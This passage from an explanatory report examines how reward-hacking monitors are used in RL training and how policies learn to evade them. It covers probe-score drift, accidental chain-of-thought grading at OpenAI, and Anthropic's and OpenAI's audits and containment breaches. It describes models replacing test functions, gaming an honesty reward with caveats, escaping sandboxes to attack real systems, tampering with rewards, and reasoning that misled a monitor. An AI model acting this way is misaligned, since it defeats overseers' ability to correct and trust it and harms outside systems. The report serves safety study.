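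### Penalizing or discarding flagged episodes

*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with *screening*, which removes flagged answers from the update so that the policy learns nothing from them. The penalty was 3.0 points, enough to cancel the reward for passing the tests. The researchers tried both methods with four types of monitor, running each combination three times for 200 steps:

- the puzzle's real tests, which identify every hack
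- the real tests with some verdicts deliberately flipped, which lowered their accuracy to 90% or 70%
- a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text
- a judging model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the code.

With the real tests as the monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained either way also solved more held-out puzzles than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

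The 0.9% is surprising because a perfect monitor had removed every hack from training. The researchers note that correct answers that also replaced `run_tests` stayed in training, so the model replaced the function more and more often. Screening does not discourage this. With a penalty, a caught hack scores below the group's average whenever another answer in the group is correct, so training makes hacks less likely.

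Screening did worse than the penalty when monitors were imperfect. Hacking took over in one of the three screening runs with the probe and two of the three with the judge, while no penalty run with either monitor went above 20% hacks. Across all monitors, hacking passed 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but the failures had plausible causes. In one screening run, the monitor came to flag more than half of all answers, which left few to learn from, and the hacks it missed dominated the update.

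The one penalty run that failed used the real tests as a monitor with 90% accuracy. As calculated earlier, a hack still earns 0.8 points on average with such a monitor, so hacking remained the best option on puzzles the policy couldn't solve. A penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have deducted more points whenever the monitor wrongly flagged an honest answer.

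Such false alarms are the main drawback of penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more puzzles than models trained with penalties (p = 0.03). The judge is an extreme case. It judged only half of the answers correctly during training, yet its penalties kept hacking low because it flagged 85% to 95% of the hacks. But it also raised many false alarms, and the model trained with its penalties learned much less about coding.

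The experiment also gave an early hint that recall changes during training. In the runs where hacking became dominant, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps, while in the other runs it changed little. There were too few runs to be sure that the policy had learned to evade the monitor.

### Longer runs with more repetitions

In the 2026 experiments by Wong and colleagues, which had ten runs of 400 steps per setting, most runs with a penalty from a probe or a judge still ended in reward hacking. In 2025, however, the probe penalty had stopped hacking in all three runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2025 probe was trained on examples of this loophole, while the standard 2026 probe was trained on other datasets.

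A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers built a new probe from the hacks in three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with a penalty from the probe. None ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with the puzzles in a different order, but in those runs the policy's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. When the trained model and the original model were given the same responses, the probe's scores were on average 0.32 lower for the trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This drop was no smaller than the 0.24 for the standard probe. A policy can learn to lower a monitor's scores even when hacking never takes over, and a developer who looked only at the hacking rate would miss that the monitor had become less reliable.

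Accuracy before training poorly predicted which monitors would work well during it. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping verdicts from the real tests. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors did as well as or better than real probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn, while a real monitor tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Four judge models also had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the puzzles by the end, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

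Runs with larger penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps were less likely to end in hacking (r = −0.65), but the probe's scores also drifted further in those runs (r = −0.24, a weak correlation). Light penalties did not stop the hacking at all. When penalties were twice the usual size and grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers. Screening avoided the drift in probe scores entirely, although hacks that the probe had misjudged from the beginning still spread. Screening had no such benefit with judges.

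Some evidence still supports training against a good monitor. In *Countdown-Code*, a flat penalty for detected hacks cut hacking to below 20% while the share of correct answers kept rising. That penalty relied on the true reward, so the policy had little room to evade it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post, collects results for weaker monitors, including one from the research group FAR, which trained models against a lie detector that read their internal activity. The models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time when it caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but they lied less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. Strong *KL regularization*, a penalty for moving away from the original model, also led to honesty.

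The post concludes that developers should probably train on some monitors, preferably strong ones that differ from each other. This may well produce better models than ignoring the flags, but it makes the flag rate a poor measure of the bad behavior that remains, because training has pushed the policy to lower that rate.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Developers can also put pressure on a monitor unintentionally if a grader receives the policy's chain of thought along with its answer. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that this had happened in training runs for several released models. OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning because it had found that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves.

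A new automated system discovered the accident, which affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, which then published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review reports that accidental CoT grading affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it discusses three kinds of evidence.

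- OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI measured how various amounts of training on graded reasoning changed properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties did not change substantially.

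Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence that the accident did no damage, because a large effect would have shown up. But a small effect might have gone unnoticed, and small effects can add up over a very long training run. For example, two graders with slightly different prompts could plausibly disagree on 3% of episodes, which would make it hard to notice if access to the reasoning changed the verdict on 1%.

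One of Redwood's hypothetical scenarios shows what the tests could miss. In it, the policy's reasoning mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader gives a lower reward only in those cases. Over the run, the policy could learn to stop mentioning this and otherwise reason as before, which would leave the monitorability score unchanged. These cases would make up 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in a million episodes. (The review gives 150 in a million, which is ten times too high.) OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

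Whether so little pressure matters depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood thinks it plausible that even a tiny fraction of that total is more training than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines has used. OpenAI's own experiments partly ease this concern, but only for the properties they measured. A habit of occasionally mentioning a bad motive could disappear faster than a tone of confidence. So could remarks that a grader is easy to fool, which exploit monitors rely on and which may be rare in a policy's reasoning.

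The type of pressure matters as well as the amount. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues, who classify rewards on the reasoning by how they relate to the reward on the final output. The two rewards conflict if, for example, a model earns more for output that uses an exploit but less for reasoning that mentions the exploit. Training with conflicting rewards reduced monitorability in their experiments, although models also struggled to learn to satisfy both. The 1.5% figure can't be used to determine how many of the affected episodes had such a conflict.

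Redwood judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. It puts the chance that the models learned to suppress signs of power-seeking or something similarly worrying at roughly 3%. Both figures are one reviewer's estimates, made by taking OpenAI's reports at face value. Redwood adds that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

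The review also warns against focusing on this one kind of accident. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier models, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Training on outputs alone can also change how a model reasons. A reader replied that fine-tuning on reasoning might do harm even if the earlier model was easy to monitor, because the new model could learn that its reasoning is supposed to look nice. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice but guessed that it matters little if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning.

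### Choosing environments and checkpoints

Developers respond to flags even if no flag or reasoning reaches a grader. They may restart a run from an earlier checkpoint, drop a group of tasks, or release the version with the fewest flags. The Redwood Research post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking might only hide a model's tendency to hack, by favoring misbehavior that is more likely to go undetected.

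The two columns of the earlier illustration could also describe two checkpoints from different runs. A developer who picked the checkpoint with fewer flags would then be picking the one with nearly twice as many exploits.

Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags also favors checkpoints that got few flags by chance. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same exploit rate and each should get ten flags on average. The lowest of the ten counts will typically be about five, so a developer who reports that count makes the chosen checkpoint look about twice as good as it is. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes corrects this error, but not the bias toward exploits that the monitor misses.

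Matt MacDermott offers a partial reply to the selection argument, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes. In his example, 90% of training methods produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to circumvent it. If developers train models to pass, nearly all of them pass, and still only 10% are aligned. If developers instead discard every model that fails and try another method, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

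$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1}=50\%$$

Using a test to decide which models to discard preserves much of the value that the test would lose if models were trained against it. A training algorithm adjusts the model thousands of times in whatever direction raises the score, while a developer deciding whether to discard a model makes only one yes-or-no decision.

The example assumes that earlier test results don't affect later attempts. Developers who study the flags and use them to adjust the next run are doing something closer to training. The advantage of selection also depends on the test failing the models it should. A monitor with 5% recall would pass most checkpoints that contain hard-to-see exploits, and the selection process would not correct that.

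### Repairing the environment

When a monitor flags an exploit, developers can fix the flaw in the environment instead of penalizing the episode. In an example OpenAI described in 2025, a coding agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. After staff noticed each hack, they repaired the environments and the hacking rate fell.

Unlike a penalty, a complete repair of a flaw in the environment removes the reward from every exploit of that flaw, including those the monitor would have missed, so the policy gains nothing by writing the exploit differently. An incomplete repair may block only the version the monitor flagged, in which case it works much like a penalty because other versions still earn the full reward.

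Even when developers repair every flaw the monitor finds, a later lack of flags is weaker evidence that an environment is sound, because the remaining flaws are mostly ones the monitor tends to miss. Suppose 100 environments have flaws, 80 with obvious exploits and 20 with subtle ones, and the monitor would detect exploitation in 95% of the first group and 5% of the second. If developers repair everything it finds, 4 obvious flaws and 19 subtle ones remain. Reducing the number of flawed environments from 100 to 23 is a real improvement. But the monitor would have found 77% of the original flawed environments, and a monitor with the same abilities would find only about 21% of those that remain.

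Repairing the environment therefore avoids much of the pressure on the policy, but not the selection by developers. Its benefit is also easier to verify, because an attacker can try to exploit the repaired environment by any means, and this test doesn't rely on the monitor. Wong and colleagues, whose work is mostly about improving monitoring, also conclude that better monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design.

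### Held-out checks

A monitor that has never influenced training puts no pressure on the policy to evade it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore suggests using some of the available checks for training and keeping the rest for evaluation. A held-out check is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the checks used in training.

Wong and colleagues tested this with judging models. In three runs where the policy had trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in the training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. These estimates are very uncertain (for GLM 5.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 48%), and the researchers note that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Still, all the judges were language models with the same prompt, and keeping three of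 them out of training gave little protection. The real tests remained accurate throughout because they work differently.

Researchers disagree about how far this problem extends to tools that read a model's internal activity. Bronson Schoen argues that developers can still check a model's reasoning after training on its outputs, and its internals after training on its reasoning, but that once they train on the internals, they have no deeper level left to check, and the absence of bad behavior may only mean that the internals have become misleading. Neel Nanda replies that there are many ways to read internals. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex one may still work, so researchers should find out which methods break before ruling out training on internals. He expects that developers could probably build a new probe for evaluation after training against a fixed one. He is more worried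 about methods that keep retraining the probe during the run, since the model might then lose any internal representation that a probe can read.

Schoen's point about keeping a check in reserve applies to exploit monitoring whoever is right about internals. Developers also weaken a held-out check each time they change the run because of its result. If they consult it after every checkpoint, it gradually becomes part of the selection process, so they should save at least one check for the end of the run.

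### Planted flaws and updated recall

Developers can test whether the monitor's recall has changed by measuring it again during the run. They add known flaws to some environments and let the current policy attempt the tasks. Because they know each flaw, they can write a simple program to identify the episodes that exploit it. The monitor's recall is the share of those episodes that it flags. Exploits collected this way reflect the policy's current behavior, unlike a fixed set of examples from before training.

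In the earlier illustration, a sample of 50 exploits would be enough to reveal the problem, because the monitor would catch about 43 early in training and about 3 late in training. This works only if the planted flaws allow both hard-to-see and visible exploits, in roughly the same proportions as the real environments. Developers don't know those proportions, so it is safer to report recall separately for each kind of flaw and use the lowest figure in the bound. At 5% recall, 10,000 episodes without a flag would bound the exploit rate at 0.6%, compared with 0.03% at 95% recall.

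The planted episodes must not contribute to training. Otherwise, the policy would learn to exploit flaws, and if flagged episodes were penalized, it would also learn which exploits the monitor misses. The method can measure recall only for exploits that someone has thought to make possible and that the policy then carries out.

### Graders that can't see the reasoning

To protect reasoning as evidence, developers can remove it from the text before any grader receives the episode. They then need to verify that the removal works in every environment, since many teams may build environments separately. Redwood Research proposes two inexpensive tests:

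- Read a random sample of the exact inputs that graders receive. If 1.5% of them contain reasoning, a sample of 100 has a 78% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 99% chance.
- Change the reasoning in recorded episodes, leave everything else alone, and grade them again. If the scores change by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader can see the reasoning.

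Redwood guesses that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up. Reading samples would probably miss a leak that affects fewer than 0.01% of episodes, though such a leak could still matter if it occurs near the end of training. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has such a process. The same post, published before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure.

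Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only the direct pressure. A policy that learns to write answers that look good to a grader may start to reason in the same style. Redwood considers it very plausible that this spillover affects monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did. GPT-6 Astra gained more control over its reasoning, apparently without direct pressure. Developers who hide reasoning from their graders therefore still have to remeasure the monitor's recall as training continues.

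## How Anthropic and OpenAI audit their own training runs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI both check environments and monitor episodes on a far larger scale than the small-model experiments described so far. Most public information about this work comes from posts the companies published between August and December 2026, after agents from both had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The posts therefore cover security in more detail than grading. The companies decided what to disclose, and outside researchers have checked only small parts of their accounts.

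### Anthropic's review of environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the company's monitoring of undesirable habits learned in reinforcement learning back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to reward hack. Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. It started with a few classifiers, small programs or models that sort text into categories, and over several model generations expanded them into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs.

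The system combined a static audit with training-time monitoring. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, which was hard to scale. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and exploits and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed two new habits during the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the prompt never mentioned one. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats.

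Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing. Returning to the checkpoint removed habits that further training in the changed environments might not have removed. Without the changes, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

Before training, the excessive caveats would have been easier to find than the notes to a reviewer. An auditor could have added ten caveats to an answer and checked whether the honesty reward scored it higher. The notes had spread from environments that mentioned a reviewer to tasks that didn't, so an audit of those tasks might have found nothing wrong. Monitoring the run could reveal the notes wherever they appeared, but developers still had to trace the habit back to the environments that rewarded it.

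### The freeze in April

Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments had caused this, and while searching for them Anthropic found other problems that had built up in the code. OpenAI later reported the same accident in its own runs, in May.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It used the time for three kinds of work:

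- The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the software. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, and new technical measures reduce the risk of training on reasoning.
- The people who had built the environments tested and repaired them.
- Anthropic rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass it again before entering another training run.

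During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. That figure includes environments with broken tasks or misconfigurations, so it doesn't measure how many were hackable. It also doesn't measure how often exploits occurred, since one environment may supply many more episodes than another.

Broken tasks still matter for reward hacking. Anthropic has found that environments that allow cheating, or that a model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. One possible reason is that GRPO gives an exploit a large advantage when no honest attempt passes.

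The flagged environments were already in production, so the earlier checks had either missed their problems or had not led to fixes. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Reviewers can easily fall into this habit because most flags may be false when exploits are rare.

Suppose, for example, that 100 environments have flaws and the automated review flags 90 of them. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of those flags, 37 flawed environments remain in training, including 27 that the automated review had caught. Better decisions about flags could therefore recover up to 27 environments, compared with at most 10 from improving the automated review. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the people who build environments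 so that fewer flags are false.

The next table assigns each problem to the part of the process that failed.

| Problem | What failed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic detected Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking only late in training | Monitoring |
| Mythos Preview learned to write to a reviewer and pile on disclaimers | Static audit, though Anthropic caught the habits during the run |
| New environments arrived faster than Anthropic could vet them | Capacity of the static audit and of the people judging flags |
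| Over 10% of production environments needed attention in April | Static audit, and possibly the handling of earlier flags |
| Reviewers dismissed correct flags | People handling flags |
| Some runs trained on reasoning | The training software, which exposed the reasoning |

An audit that examined only tasks and graders could have missed the accident with the reasoning. The tasks and graders might all have been correct while the software between them passed along text that should not have affected the reward. Detecting this requires checking the training pipeline, for example with the two tests that Redwood proposed.

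### Training on 80 hackable environments

To find out what its audits might be preventing, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments with known flaws. Monitoring had caught a model exploiting flaws in some of these environments during at least one real training run, and reviewers had found the others hackable during quality checks.

The model learned to reward hack at a high rate and also misbehaved in tests that had little to do with its training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal systems and those of outside organizations. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Another language model simulated the results of all its actions, so no real system was at risk.

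Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking during training can lead a model to take a long series of potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

The misbehavior seemed to depend on the prospect of a high reward. In its reasoning, the model often expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving would not earn a high reward. The researchers also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. A developer who tested it only in ordinary conversations could therefore have missed the problem.

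The experiment is strong evidence that flawed environments can do more than teach a few bad coding habits, but weaker evidence about the harm from flaws that remain after an audit. All 80 environments were hackable, whereas a production run mixes flawed environments with sound ones, and a much smaller share of flawed environments might have a weaker effect or none. Anthropic had also found the flaws in these 80 environments. Those still in production are the ones its audits missed, and they may be subtler and teach different habits.

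Comparing the trained model with the starting model also can't separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of additional training. To separate them, researchers would have to train a second copy of the starting model for equally long on repaired versions of the same environments.

Anthropic believes its investment in monitoring and reducing reward hacking is a major reason its production models are unlikely to seek reward in more dangerous ways. The experiment makes this plausible, but the production models also received other training, and Anthropic reports evidence that environments designed to teach aligned behavior can also substantially reduce reward hacking. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws contributed to its own security incidents, but doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause.

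### A search that missed some transcripts

Those incidents led to a much larger search of Anthropic's records. On July 30, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three cases, all during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an AI agent for the search instead of examining every transcript in the same way. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models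 and was preparing an independent investigation. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

However well a search reads the transcripts it examines, it has zero recall for those it never receives.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning episodes, many evaluations unrelated to security, and logs of agents working for other agents. An automated scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

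Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search has high recall. Even if it had only a 47% chance of catching each incident, it would have a 5% chance of catching all four. The four incidents also came from evaluations by the same partner and had the same kind of configuration error, so they are a poor sample of other possible incidents.

The search included training episodes but did not audit their graders. Its first stage discarded anything without a web address, so it would have missed an answer that replaces a test function, which contains none. Finding such exploits in the same transcripts would require a different first stage.

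Anthropic also used the incidents to test its monitors. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behavior. But an offline monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. The model's reasoning contained repeated claims that the environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as doing no real harm.

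In this case, the reasoning gave the monitor a misleading explanation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them individual tool results without the earlier context. A monitor might do better if it judged the evidence before reading the policy's explanation, but Anthropic's test used the model itself and doesn't show how well such a monitor would work.

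Anthropic also looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in its training. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they didn't become more frequent as training continued. This suggests to Anthropic that its environments do not directly reward the habit. The inference is reasonable if the method for finding examples remained equally sensitive throughout the run. The analysis did not identify a single cause.

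### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

OpenAI also found a gap in its monitoring. In July, its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every training run and evaluation that used tools. The monitors for misaligned behavior were not active in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

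OpenAI had extended the monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs by the time it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on October 29, 2026. The system has four layers, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
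| 2 | An investigating agent reads the full history, reconstructs events and can run code in a sandbox |
| 3 | In sensitive cases, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag, which makes it possible to estimate how many problems they miss. If the reviewer found two real problems in that sample, the best estimate would be 40 in all the unflagged activity.

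The sample can't be used to estimate recall on frontier training runs, because these skip the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes and reports that the episodes go directly to the reviewing model. The reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. To estimate recall on training runs, OpenAI would need to sample episodes that the reviewer had cleared.

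In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as generating the monitored activity, though the figure varies widely between workloads. This estimate predates the October description, so it may have changed.

OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. In October, according to Diario TI, the company was still working on a safeguard to make the pause automatic. Because of false alarms, the system can call staff at any hour only for alerts from frontier training, while alerts about most other activity wait until working hours.

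When an episode triggers the monitors, OpenAI doesn't lower its reward or remove it from training. This avoids two of the pressures that could teach a policy to evade a monitor. But a flagged exploit still earns its full reward, and training keeps reinforcing it until someone fixes the environment or stops the run, so a quick response matters even when the exploit does no immediate damage.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. Diario TI points out that OpenAI didn't publish the detection rates. Without them, readers can't calculate how many problems the monitors might have missed in a run with few flags.

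The published tests concern individual incidents. OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack with the new monitors running, and the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring system because of this incident, so the replay is a poor guide to how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar attack.

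A case from September is better evidence because it was a new event in a live training run. A model reached the internet through a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Business Today reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Still, we can't tell from one success how many other breaches went unnoticed.

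METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They found that the version from before the expansion might have missed about 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between May and July. The monitor did not check the points where an agent condensed its earlier work. It also ran only when an agent returned control to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay the review indefinitely. The testers didn't evaluate the later changes, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary.

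### Containment breaches and flawed graders

A company can monitor every training run without looking for every kind of problem. Monitoring for *containment breaches*, in which a model reaches a system that its sandbox should have blocked, can miss a flawed grader. Such a grader can give full marks to a wrong answer while the model stays inside its sandbox.

| | Containment breach | Exploit of a flawed grader |
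|---|---|---|
| Example | A model reaches the live internet from a training run | A model replaces the test function |
| Useful evidence | Network traffic, use of passwords, access to other systems | The submitted work, a stronger grader, the reasoning |
| Main harm | Damage to outside or internal systems | Training reinforces the exploit |
| Response | Block the action or stop the run, then repair the sandbox | Repair the environment, and roll back if necessary |

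Grader exploits and sandbox escapes can occur together. The Avalon agents used internet access to exploit the grader by downloading bug fixes from GitHub, so blocking that access would also have removed the exploit. But a model can replace `run_tests` without network access, and it could escape its sandbox without earning extra reward.

OpenAI's August description of its monitoring concentrates on containment and security. The automated investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI describes its work on graders separately, as part of alignment training. In that work, OpenAI improves reward models to detect unsafe behavior and tries to reduce behavior that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders.

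By October, the monitoring overlapped more with the search for exploits. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewing model looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. OpenAI also uses separate security investigators, which look for incidents that need intervention, and alignment investigators, which look for behavior worth studying. A model that openly plans to deceive a grader would probably fall under alignment. An accidental pass or a rewarded verbal habit might not fall under either category, because it can happen without deception or an unauthorized action.

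Anthropic made similar changes after its own incidents. It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. It had modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or a better classifier.

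Developers can also audit containment before a run. Anthropic advises its evaluation partners to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape under close supervision, without internet access. It also recommends checking that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't complete a task may look for a way around the intended limits. This check also helps with grading, since cheating may be the only way to earn reward on an impossible task.

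### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would become *safety cases*, structured arguments about a system's risks, backed by evidence, which aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them equally rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior.

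The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. Several of them deal directly with flawed environments and the evidence from monitoring:

- AI agents and people review the training data and remove problems before the model trains on them.
- Graders penalize attempts to exploit the environment.
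- Automated graders can't see the model's chain of thought.
- A live monitor with high recall looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run automatically.
- Developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
- The company stores transcripts in a form that nobody can alter later.

The guidelines combine penalties from graders with a separate monitor, a division that works best if the two make different mistakes.

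A safety case that relies on a monitor raising no flags would also need evidence of the monitor's recall on the current policy. The permanent transcripts would help because developers could search them again after discovering a new kind of exploit, as Anthropic did when it widened its search for security incidents.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and again before external release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Because OpenAI can't yet rely fully on a model's alignment during training, it depends more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring then. It runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models repeatedly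 try to break the isolation.

OpenAI also measures monitorability during training and before deployment. These measurements could reveal a decline like the one in GPT-6 Astra while developers can still change the run. They are weaker evidence about exploits, since a monitor that detects when a hint influenced an answer may still miss a flaw in a test suite.
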